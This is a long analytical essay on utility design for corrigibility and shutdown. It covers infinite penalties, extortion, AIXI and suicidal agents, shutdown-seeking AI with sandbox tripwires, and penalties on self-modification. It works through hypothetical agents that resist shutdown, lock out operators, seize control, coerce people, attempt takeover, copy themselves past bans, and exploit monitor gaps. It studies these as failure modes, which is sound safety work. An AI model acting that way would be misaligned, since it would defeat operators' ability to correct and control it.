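| Action | Probability of shutdown | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round | 0.000001 | 10 |
| Barricading itself in the depot | 0.000000999 | 0 |

A robot that gives avoiding shutdown lexicographic priority chooses the barricade, even though the barricade ruins the task and lowers the probability of shutdown by only one in a billion. It would make the same choice if the normal round delivered ten million parcels, because it compares parcels only when the probabilities of shutdown are equal. For a robot that expects to deliver only ten parcels, a finite penalty would have to exceed the value of ten billion parcels to produce this choice.

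The delivery task affects the robot's choice only when two actions carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens in a complicated world. Turning left rather than right, for example, changes which people the robot meets, and so the chance that one of them will complain to the operator. The designer meant to add a safety rule to the delivery task, but in practice the rule determines almost all of the robot's choices.

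The robot's probabilities are also only estimates, and no estimate of such a rare event is accurate to one part in a billion. Errors in the robot's model of the world will therefore determine many of its choices. A larger penalty makes this worse, because it makes the robot more sensitive to differences in probability that may not exist.

Far-fetched possibilities become important for the same reason. A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods might also offer infinite rewards, and one of them might punish people for betting on Pascal's God. The robot has to weigh similar possibilities against each other. The barricade might protect it from shutdown, or it might alarm a passer-by who calls the operator. If the ordinary considerations balance out, the robot acts on the least far-fetched of the remaining possibilities.

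The encyclopedia describes a similar argument about public policy, which Stich attributed to Mazzocchi and criticised, for banning all recombinant DNA research if it had even the smallest possibility of creating a killer bacterium. In the encyclopedia's interpretation, this gives that outcome a utility of −∞. But a ban would leave some risk, since a laboratory might break it or a dangerous strain might evolve by itself. With the usual arithmetic, both options therefore have an expected utility of −∞, and the ban is no better than no ban. With lexicographic priority, the ban is better, but so is banning anything else that makes such a bacterium slightly more likely.

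### The continuity axiom

The representation theorem for expected utility covers only agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms. In the version that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved, one of the four axioms is continuity. In the form that Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, uses, it applies to any outcomes $A$, $B$ and $C$ such that the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. For any such outcomes, there is a probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that

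$$B \sim [A, p, C].$$

The agent is indifferent between having $B$ for certain and taking a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

Let $A$ be a day with ten parcels delivered, $B$ a day with nine, and $C$ the penalised event. If the penalty is −1,000, a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise is worth as much as $B$ when $10p - 1{,}000(1-p) = 9$, which gives $p = 1{,}009/1{,}010$. The robot will therefore accept a risk of up to about one in a thousand for one extra parcel. A larger finite penalty reduces the risk it will accept, but never to zero.

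With a penalty of −∞, no such $p$ exists. The robot prefers nine certain parcels to the gamble for every $p$ below 1, and prefers the gamble only when $p$ is 1. Its preferences therefore violate continuity, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. A designer who writes −∞ into a utility function can't use the theorem to justify building an agent that maximises the function's expected value.

This doesn't make the robot incoherent. A lexicographic ranking has no circular preferences, which Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove. Some philosophers, including Hájek, also deny that rationality requires continuity. So the designer shouldn't expect a capable agent to notice the −∞ and correct it.

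Many people have preferences like the robot's about the worst outcomes. Stefánsson asks whether a rational planner would accept a small enough risk of existential catastrophe to add one minute of happy life for one person to an already fantastic future. Someone who rejects every such risk, however small, rejects continuity. So does anyone who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

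The usual reply is that people constantly run small risks of death for trivial gains. For example, somebody who drops a £5 note may cross the road again to pick it up. Stefánsson answers that this doesn't show that refusing would be irrational, and that people may not think of the risk at the time.

His own argument shows how much else a person must give up to reject continuity. He ranks outcomes from worst to best and assumes that the agent accepts suitable gambles between neighbouring outcomes. He also assumes that the agent will exchange one bad outcome in a gamble for a slightly worse one if the odds improve enough. If the agent's indifference is transitive, these small exchanges combine, and the agent must accept some gamble that risks the worst outcome for a marginal gain.

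To keep a penalty of −∞, the designer has to break this chain somewhere. A shutdown, for example, can last a second, a minute or a year. Suppose the designer counts an outage as a shutdown only if it lasts more than a minute. The robot will then treat a 60-second outage as an ordinary delay but do anything to avoid a 61-second one. A penalty of −∞ also rules out a compromise that Stefánsson suggests for people who are wary of catastrophic risk, in which a large enough improvement can justify a small enough chance of catastrophe.

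### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The difficulty isn't confined to infinite utilities. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
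- A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

A robot with a lexicographic penalty is extremely timid, since it will pass up any gain to avoid any increase in the probability of the event. Francis's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, illustrates unreasonable timidity with someone who sits at home and runs out of toilet paper because a car might kill them on the way to the shops. The robot is worse off, because staying at home is not perfectly safe either, and it would have to work out whether a car was more likely to come through the kitchen wall or the bedroom wall.

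One popular way to limit such behaviour is to have the agent treat very small probabilities as zero. If the robot ignored anything below one in 100,000, both actions in the table would count as safe and it would deliver its parcels. But if it takes 100,000 steps that each carry a risk of nine in a million, it can ignore the risk at every step and still have a 59% chance of being shut down. It could apply the cut-off to whole plans instead, but then it would ignore a risk just below the cut-off and give infinite weight to one just above it. Another approach is to bound the utility function, which rules out −∞. The trilemma applies to both approaches, so each must have at least one of the three features.

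### What each penalty leads to

The designer could attach the −∞ to shutdown by the operators, self-destruction, the loss of the off switch, or a catastrophe. A robot with a lexicographic penalty looks for the action that makes the penalised event least likely, so its behaviour differs greatly depending on which event the designer chooses.

If the penalty is on shutdown, the result is survival fetishism. The robot may deliver parcels while that is the best way to keep the operator content, but it will stop if it finds a better way to avoid shutdown, such as locking the operator out. It will also disobey when somebody presses the button. If the shutdown penalty were −1,000, the designer could make the robot obey by assigning −1,001 to disobedience, but no number is lower than −∞. Attaching the −∞ to the press instead would allow the robot to obey, because shutting down after a press would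 add no further penalty, but the robot would still do anything beforehand to prevent the press.

The robot's behavior also depends on the period the penalty covers. If the penalty applies only to shutdown today, the robot will protect itself today even if that leaves it worse off tomorrow. If it applies to shutdown at any time, the robot has to plan for the whole future, and it will accumulate spare parts, backup power and copies of itself for as long as each one makes shutdown less likely.

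Penalising self-destruction also tends to produce survival fetishism, where the robot avoids roads as well as ledges, and refuses a command to switch itself off if the definition of self-destruction covers that. If the definition covers only destruction by the robot's own actions, the penalty can have the opposite effect. The robot is then least likely to incur the penalty when somebody else has switched it off, because it can no longer act.

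If the penalty is for losing the off switch, the robot puts keeping the switch working above everything else. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues rejected a similar idea, that an agent should ensure "at all costs" that it and its subagents can still be shut down. They argued that such an agent would use up valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down if asked.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the switch has a hidden fault, and that each test would reveal the fault half the time. After ten clean tests, the chance of a fault is about one in 100,000. After twenty, it is about one in 100 million. The chance never reaches zero, so another test always reduces the risk, and the robot keeps testing. The robot will stop only if testing starts to wear the switch out, or if it finds a bigger risk to deal with.

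People are likely to be the bigger risk to the switch. The robot will guard it against thieves and vandals, but also against an engineer who comes to replace it with a better one, because the robot would have no working switch during the repair. A penalty meant to keep the robot open to correction therefore gives it a reason to obstruct its operators. If the designer instead penalises *running* without a working switch, the robot can avoid the penalty more easily by shutting itself down.

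A penalty on catastrophe can also make immediate self-shutdown the best action, but it can do the reverse. Suppose the robot's normal round adds one in a million to the risk of a catastrophe. It could shut itself down, which removes that risk, or it could seize control of the city. Seizing control would remove nine tenths of the risk that other people pose, but would add 20 in a million because the robot might make a disastrous mistake. Adding up the risks gives these totals, in chances per million:

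| Action | If other people pose a risk of 10 | If other people pose a risk of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round | 11 | 101 |
| Shutting itself down | 10 | 100 |
| Seizing control | 21 | 30 |

If the robot thinks that other people pose a risk of 10 in a million, it shuts itself down. If it thinks they pose a risk of 100 in a million, it seizes control and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, even though the penalty doesn't cover being switched off. The threshold is about 22 in a million, and an operator is unlikely to know the robot's estimate precisely enough to predict which it will do. The robot never does its normal round, because shutting down always carries a risk that is lower by one in a million.

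The designer could penalise only the catastrophes that the robot itself causes. The risk from other people then no longer affects the calculation, and shutting down is the better choice in both columns. A robot that shuts down is safer than one that seizes control, but it still delivers no parcels.

### Extortion

Anyone who can make an event more likely can exploit an agent that will give up anything to avoid it. Suppose a stranger threatens to cut the robot's power unless it hands over its parcels. The robot gives avoiding shutdown lexicographic priority. It puts the chance that he will carry out the threat at one in a billion, but it thinks that handing over the parcels would halve that chance. If nothing else affects the risk of shutdown, it hands them over. A robot with a penalty of −1,000 for shutdown would refuse, because it would value the reduction in risk at only half a millionth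 of a parcel.

The size of the demand makes no difference either. The stranger can ask for the keys to the depot as easily as for one parcel, provided that giving him the keys doesn't itself make a shutdown more likely. He also needs very little evidence for his threat. An ordinary extortion victim weighs the demand against the danger, so an implausible threat gets the extortionist little, but this robot gives the demand no weight. Philosophers call a case in which the threat or promise has almost no evidence behind it Pascal's mugging.

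The robot will refuse a threat only if it expects that giving in would encourage other people to make threats, and that those later threats would add more risk of a shutdown than the present one. A stranger can still get what he wants by making his threat in private, or by persuading the robot that nobody will hear of it. If two people make opposite demands, the robot obeys the one it thinks is more likely to carry out the threat.

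With the usual arithmetic for infinity, the robot cannot be extorted this way, because its options tie with or without the threat. Extortion works only if the robot can compare risks.

The penalised event determines who gains this power over the robot. If the penalty is on shutdown, anyone who can reach the power supply gains it. If the penalty is on losing the off switch, anyone who can cut the switch's wires can give the robot orders, even though the designer added the penalty to keep the operators in charge. If the penalty is on catastrophe, the robot serves whoever can most credibly threaten to cause one. Penalising only the robot's own actions makes extortion harder, because an extortionist then has to make the robot itself destroy the switch or cause the catastrophe. He might still threaten to trick or reprogram it into doing so.

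## Agents that end themselves, by accident and by design

An agent can end itself even if nobody attached a penalty or bonus to its survival. Many AI systems collect reward at each step, and a system that has stopped running collects 0 from then on. Stopping is therefore worse than continuing if every further step would bring a positive reward, and better if every further step would bring a negative one. A designer who chose negative rewards just to make the agent finish quickly may have built a suicidal agent, meaning one that prefers its own shutdown or destruction to continuing and acts to bring it about.

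### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose learning agent. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight, so no real computer could run it.

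Some of these hypotheses are programs that stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all and throw them out. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose that only two percepts are possible after some action, and AIXI gives one of them a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3. The remaining 0.1 doesn't belong to any percept. For a model $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the shortfall is

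$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

Martin and colleagues interpret this as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying, because an agent that receives no percept never chooses another action.

They then show that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The value of a plan is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability and by a discount for delay. Missing probability adds no terms to this sum, and a permanent state with a reward of 0 adds only zeros, so the totals are the same and nobody has to program an attitude to death into the agent.

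Two more theorems concern an agent that knows its environment. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every alternative to death has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The paper describes the change as a move from rewards in [0, 1] to rewards in [−1, 0], but the proof needs rewards strictly below 0, because an agent that could collect exactly 0 for ever would have no preference between that and death.

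Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the agent's behaviour because the implicit reward of 0 for death stays the same. Subtracting 8 from the delivery robot's shutdown utility, but not from its normal utility, had the same kind of effect. If the designer adds an explicit death state to the model and shifts its reward along with the others, the agent's preferences don't change.

Positive rewards don't produce survival fetishism, though, because the agent compares death with finite gains. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the agent before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. Always playing safe is worth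 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the risky action's reward were greater than 3, the agent would choose it at every step despite the 50% chance of ending itself each time.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability has much to do with death, since they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. When a hypothesis stops making predictions, the gap may just represent ignorance about what comes next. They explore a cautious rule, based on a Choquet integral, that values the gap by assuming the worst possible rewards follow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the agent assumes it will get 0 for ever, and the rule agrees with Martin and colleagues. With rewards in [−1, 0], the agent assumes it will get −1 for ever, so it avoids the gap that it would otherwise have sought as an escape. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't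 change the agent's choices under this rule, because the constant is added to the worst case too.

The rule can also make an agent reckless. The lowest reward in the two-action example is 1, so an agent that follows the rule expects at least 1 per step even after its model stops making predictions. It therefore values the risky policy at 4/3 and takes it, though the policy is worth only 2/3 if the gap really is death. Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Their framework also lets a designer assign a utility directly to every history that breaks off, which replaces the accidental 0 with a chosen value.

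### What an agent learns from surviving

AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and Martin and colleagues found that this learning is biased toward believing it can't die. They compare the true, risky environment with one that is identical except that the agent can't die. Every time the agent survives a risk, it considers the safe environment more likely relative to the true one.

Suppose an agent initially gives 50% probability to the hypothesis that each step carries a 10% risk of death, and 50% to the hypothesis that there is no risk. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. Only its own death could have favoured the risky hypothesis, and it can't learn from that. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step therefore tends to 0, whatever the true chance is.

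This applies only to risks the agent has taken. An agent that lives beside a cliff and never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it may keep believing that a jump would kill it. A robot with positive rewards might similarly avoid a ledge it has never tried while growing careless on a dangerous road it has crossed many times.

### Runs that end too early, and runs that never finish

The sign of the reward has the same effect in a small example that has a fixed time limit and doesn't involve AIXI. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulation where each run lasts at most 100 steps. The goal is twelve steps away and gives a reward of 5. A ledge is one step away, and driving off it ends the run. The designer subtracts 1 for every step so that the robot will hurry. The total reward is then −12 + 5 = −7 for reaching the goal and −1 for driving off the ledge.

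| Reward per step | Reaching the goal | Driving off the ledge | Loitering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −7 | −1 | −100 |
| +1 | 17 | 1 | 100 |

The robot does best by driving off the ledge unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than 11. If the designer tries to fix this by giving the robot a reward of 1 for each step instead, it does better by loitering than by finishing. Raising the goal reward doesn't make it finish promptly, because it can loiter for 88 steps, then go to the goal and still collect the larger reward. Discounting can help if it is strong enough relative to the goal reward. Without a time limit, and with each step's reward worth 1% less than the last, the robot finishes promptly if the goal reward is more than 99.

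The robot can learn to drive off the ledge without any concept of death, because training favours short runs when every step is penalised.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe both failures in adversarial imitation learning, a method that trains an agent to copy an expert's demonstrations. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when $D$ is high. The designers have to choose a formula that turns $D$ into a reward, and the common formulas have different signs:

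- $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative. Agents trained with it may move in loops, or take tiny steps close to the expert's path, and collect reward without finishing the task.
- $\log D$ is never positive, so every step costs something. Agents trained with it do badly at tasks where the aim is to stay in the game.
- $\log D - \log(1-D)$ can have either sign, but early in training it is mostly negative, because the discriminator easily tells a clumsy beginner from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues say it is common for these agents to end the episode early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

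A three-state world illustrates the first failure. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which earns a reward of about 0.77. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing earns about 1.06, because it is rewarded twice for the same expert-like move and receives no penalty for stepping back.

A biased reward formula can also make an agent look better than it is. When the task is mostly to avoid falling over, any positive reward teaches the agent to stay upright, even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful about the expert.

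Rewards for novelty can have a similar effect. Conitzer cites experiments by Burda and colleagues in which curiosity-driven agents playing games avoided dying, even though death only returned them to the start, because the start had become too familiar to be rewarding.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to keep rewarding the agent after the episode ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it, just as it does for ordinary moves. If $r_{last}$ is the reward for the final step, $r_{end}$ the reward for the absorbing state and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the agent's return from the final step onwards is

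$$r_{last} + \gamma\, r_{end} + \gamma^2\, r_{end} + \dots = r_{last} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{end}.$$

Standard methods count only the reward for the last step, $r_{last}$, which is the same as setting the reward for the absorbing state, $r_{end}$, to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted rewards after the episode ends add up to 99 times $r_{end}$, so even a small $r_{end}$ can decide whether ending the episode is worthwhile. If the expert's episodes end, the discriminator can learn to treat ending as expert behavior.

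The paper reports that this drastically improved performance on episodic tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out two practical drawbacks: the method turns a finite task into an infinite one, and it requires adding the extra state to each environment.

The same idea fixes the delivery robot's rewards. If the penalty of 1 per step continues until step 100 whether or not the run has ended, falling off the ledge gives a total of −100 and reaching the goal gives −95. With a reward of 1 per step instead, the totals are 100 and 105. Reaching the goal is better by 5 in both cases, but the robot no longer has any reason to hurry, since reaching it at step 90 also gives −95 under the penalty. To keep the time pressure, the designer has to treat the two endings differently, for example by stopping the penalty after a delivery and continuing it after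 a fall.

These cases come from simulations and games, where the agents had no information about operators or off switches. They are good evidence that the sign of a reward can determine whether a trained agent cuts its run short, but they don't show whether a more capable system would end itself in the real world.

### Making shutdown the goal

Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards might be useful as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops a system when it becomes dangerous. An agent that receives negative rewards and can't find a way to die will perform its task well to reduce its losses. If it becomes competent enough to destroy itself, it will do that instead of improving itself further. Ordinary tripwires need a designer to specify the forbidden condition, which a clever system may get round, but a suicidal agent has no reason to get round this one. They called the proposal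 tentative and warned that such an agent is itself a safety risk, because somebody has to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

Goldstein and Robinson developed the idea into a full proposal. The AI's only final goal is shutdown, but an "unfriendly environment" prevents it from shutting down until it either does what people ask or acquires a dangerous ability. For example, developers worried about hacking lock the shutdown button in a safe with cryptographic codes and offer the AI access in return for completed tasks. The AI has to do the work unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off.

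To train such an AI, developers would put a shutdown button in its training environment and give it a large reward for every press. Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for this approach.

The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and could give the same goal to an AI that runs a business or one that writes code.

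The second benefit concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An AI that has to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made enough, so it keeps counting and making more, much as the robot in the previous section kept testing its off switch. Once an AI has shut down, it can't do anything more to make sure that it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson add, following Descartes, that a thinking agent can be certain that it exists. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, it can't wrongly believe that it has already shut down.

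The third advantage, which they consider perhaps the biggest, is the tripwire. Developers who release a system wouldn't have to watch constantly for each dangerous ability, because a system that gained one would use it to switch itself off.

The first benefit is the least secure, because training may produce a different goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI might come to value pressing the button, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. It might also try to shut down as many times as possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another failure, in which the agent comes to value the steps that lead towards shutdown for their own sake and may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

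Even an agent that learned the right goal might behave differently once it left the training environment. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves a partial guarantee. Suppose that in one environment, every policy that scores within some margin of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than $N + 1$ steps, as long as it doesn't "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the agent can return. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and an agent that always shut down before may then never shut down.

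Conitzer's version gives the AI a second goal, which it pursues only if it can't get itself shut down. The AI works inside two nested sandboxes, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it. If developers fear that the AI will learn to manipulate people, for instance, they can let it escape the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about other minds, which is easier than manipulating a real person.

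Conitzer also sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system under this scheme, mainly in order to expose what it assumes:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That system presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

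The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether they hold. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability. The second fails if abilities improve in a large jump, and the fourth depends on the restraint of people who may be competing.

### Whether such an agent would do any work

Gunter and colleagues call an agent that seeks its own shutdown fairly safe but not very useful, because it will shut down instead of doing its job. Goldstein and Robinson agree that a highly capable AI might shut itself down immediately. They reply that this would show the developers weren't yet good enough at designing environments, and that everyone should be relieved the AI wanted only to shut down. The developers could then try again with a better environment.

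That is a fair answer while the developers are experimenting, but it is less helpful to a company that needs the work done. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that some firms will build unsafe systems if safety makes systems less useful. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process and then deploying AIs with other goals, though they point out that the deployed systems would then have no tripwire.

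Conitzer worries that each time the AI shuts itself down, the developers may strengthen the inner sandbox to get some work out of it, until a dangerous system can no longer reach the button. If the scheme works well for a long time, people might also come to depend on an AI that one day finds its way out and switches itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

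The AI may also waste time looking for the button. Conitzer thinks it should be possible to make giving up after a short search clearly the best decision. That won't work if shutdown has lexicographic priority over the task, because the AI will keep searching as long as there is any chance that it will help. Goldstein and Robinson's bargain is more promising here, since it makes the task the AI's best route to shutdown.

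### Coercion

An AI that works in exchange for being shut down will do its task only while no alternative is more likely to get it shut down. If finishing the task gives it a 95% chance of shutdown and frightening its operators gives it 99%, it will frighten them. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that values shutdown highly may do harm to get itself switched off.

Goldstein and Robinson first replied in a draft on LessWrong that successful manipulation wouldn't cause significant harm, because the AI would just shut down. Commenters objected that the AI might do a great deal of harm to persuade people. One compared the shutdown-seeker with an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staples factory. Being switched off would defeat the staple-maker's aims, so the risk gives it some reason not to make threats, but a shutdown-seeker would be getting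 what it demanded. People are also more likely to give in to a shutdown-seeker, because they know it can't carry out its threat once it is off.

Another commenter recommended giving in immediately to every plausible threat, arguing that losing the AI's work would push developers to align the next one better. But under this policy the AI also learns that threats get results faster than work does.

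Goldstein and Robinson give a better reply in the published paper. The developers can restart with a new version and change its environment so that behaving badly is a worse way to get shut down than doing its work. For example, they could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't manipulate anybody. Goldstein and Robinson argue that manipulation is a decisive objection only if nobody can design an effective environment, which would be hard to show.

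Their example is an AI that produces disturbing images when its users wanted cute animals. Developers can learn from a failure like that, but they can't recover in the same way if the AI's first attempt to get their attention kills people. A slow shutdown also deters only an AI that cares about being off soon. An AI that cares only about eventually being off loses nothing by waiting, unless the shutdown might never be completed.

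In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson also suggested two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy shutdown" that the AI seeks and one for a "sad shutdown" that it avoids, so that operators could threaten a misbehaving AI. This would give the AI a reason to keep people away from the sad shutdown button, which is the problem shutdown-seeking was supposed to remove.

### Preventing a restart

What an AI does before it shuts down may depend on whether its goal is to be off once or to stay off. If it wants to stay off, people are a threat to its goal because they might switch it on again. A commenter on the draft suggested that such an AI would permanently disempower humanity before shutting down. Another imagined it starting a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to repair it.

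Goldstein and Robinson think an AI that wants to be shut down temporarily is more dangerous than one that wants to be shut down permanently. An AI that expects to be turned back on, especially one with a second goal such as making paperclips, may set up defences for the time it is off. They think an AI that wants to stay off has less reason to entrench itself. This is true once it has shut down, but the commenters were worried about what it does beforehand.

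The paper replies that an AI that tries to disempower people risks being stopped, so a quick attempt at shutdown is more reliable. It adds, following a reviewer, that people who notice an attempt to disempower them can always let the AI shut down immediately. The second point weakens the first, because if people respond to an attempted takeover by switching the AI off, the AI loses very little when the attempt fails.

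Suppose pressing the button now gives the AI a 99% chance of staying off for good, because there is a 1% chance that somebody will restart it. A takeover has a 10% chance of success, and if it succeeds, nobody can restart the AI. If it fails, people switch the AI off, and its chance of staying off is again 99%. Attempting the takeover therefore gives the AI a 99.1% chance of staying off, so an AI that cares only about staying off will attempt it.

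A preference for speed would reverse this choice. Conitzer wants the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, with as little effect on the world as possible, and he proposes giving it the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". An AI whose only goal was to press the button might find a way to do that without shutting down, while one whose only goal was to shut down might choose a destructive method. Conitzer admits that a designer still has to specify what "gracefully" means, and he sees research on limiting an AI's side effects as complementary to his proposal.

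### Many copies

All these designs involve an AI shutting "itself" down. The commenter Gwern asked what that would mean for a language-model agent such as AutoGPT, a program that calls a model many times and may run many instances at once. Each call ends on its own once it has produced its output. Stopping every call on one machine leaves the other machines running, and deleting the local copy of the model leaves any copies elsewhere intact. It is also unclear whether a compressed or retrained version of the model counts as the same AI.

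Goldstein and Robinson's side replied that for some agents, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to the "memory stream", the running record of the agent's experiences. They also predicted that an AI with general intelligence at or above the human level would have some representation of itself, which could settle what it had to shut down. On the memory stream, Gwern answered that an agent could keep the same record elsewhere, or write programs that copied it to other computers, while the official record stayed unchanged.

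That representation could also cause problems. In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI might believe it is identical with all its copies, or with all similar systems, and try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every part of itself was off. If it instead identified itself with a single instance, it would shut down only that instance, and the tripwire would stop just one of many copies.

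An AI might also build a different AI to help it finish its tasks sooner. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to give this helper a shutdown goal too, because it would worry about unpredictable behaviour as its own designers did. Gwern objects that the AI's only goal is its own shutdown, so it has no reason to care what the helper does after it shuts down. It would only have a reason to stop the helper from interfering with that shutdown.

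## Penalties on self-modification, and wireheading

An AI that can build a helper can probably also edit its own program. It might delete a safety rule, damage itself by accident, or swap its goal for an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess-playing agent that submits its moves through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface also lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it only needs to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

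A designer who tries to prevent this with an enormous penalty on self-modification has to define self-modification, and most definitions cover either too much or too little.

### What a ban covers

Suppose the delivery robot's operators want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If a penalty of −1,000 applies to any change in the function, the correction triggers it. The calculation is then the same as for a penalty on shutdown, and the robot will give up to 449 units of task value to make a correction less likely.

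The designer could penalise only the changes the robot makes itself. The robot would still have its ordinary reason to resist correction, and it would also refuse to install a correction if the operators asked it to.

Another difficulty is that learning also changes an agent. A robot that learns that a bridge is closed will act differently tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a policy as a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and observations. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring, follows one such rule from start to finish, so its learning doesn't count as self-modification. This definition is hard to apply to a neural network, which stores its knowledge of roads and whatever goals it has in the same set of numbers. To ban changes to the goals without banning learning, a designer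 would have to find the goals among those numbers.

The paper also counts accidental damage as self-modification, such as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. If avoiding self-modification had lexicographic priority, the rover would drive only when standing still was riskier. The ban would also stop an agent from making its program faster without changing what the program does. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only such improvements.

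The robot can also get around the ban by building a successor instead of changing itself. It could copy its program to a second machine, delete the ban from the copy and hand over the parcels. If the penalty covers only changes to the first robot, that robot incurs no penalty when the copy rewrites itself. It will therefore prefer a copy without the ban whenever that copy would deliver more parcels. (Agents designed to be indifferent to shutdown can neglect their successors in a similar way.) The designer could penalise building other agents as well, but would then have to decide whether that includes writing a route-planning script, hiring a courier or asking another AI system for help.

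### Searching for loopholes

Soares and colleagues considered a list of such penalties, including one for building new agents without shutdown buttons, and found the approach generally unsatisfactory. They objected to penalising deception because an agent with a reason to deceive will search for a form of deception that the definition misses. The same objection applies to the other penalties.

As a toy model, suppose each way round a rule that the agent thinks of has an independent 1% chance of escaping the designer's definition. An agent that considers ten ways has about a 10% chance of finding a loophole. With 100 ways, the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the penalty.

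The size of the penalty does matter if the agent is unsure whether the definition covers its plan. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, a penalty of −1,000 lowers the plan's expected utility by 10, and a penalty of −1,000,000 lowers it by 10,000. The larger penalty deters the agent from doubtful plans, but also makes it worth putting more effort into finding a plan that the definition clearly doesn't cover.

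Soares and colleagues say that corrigibility problems arise only when an agent is autonomous and generally intelligent enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. For example, a robot that can't think about its operators' beliefs can't look for unusual ways to change them. But much simpler processes can find gaps in a specification. Soares and colleagues mention an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error modelled on evolution, to design an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

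Training itself can also search for loopholes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) examines language models trained with a monitor that detects reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward against the developer's intent. In its experiments with programmed judges, subtracting reward for detected hacks prevented those hacks, but the models still learned the ones the monitor missed. A model trained this way can exploit a loophole without having looked for one. So the basic argument needs only an optimiser that tries many options, such as the training algorithm. The more alarming version, in which the agent itself invents new ways to mislead people, does need a capable agent.

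### Three ways to value a future self

A penalty on self-modification may also be unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent's willingness to modify itself depends on how it values the future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function (or policy) it will have at the next step. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at time $t$, $h_k$ the history up to time $k$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

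A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then, so it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k).$$

The other two agents judge the whole future by the function they have now:

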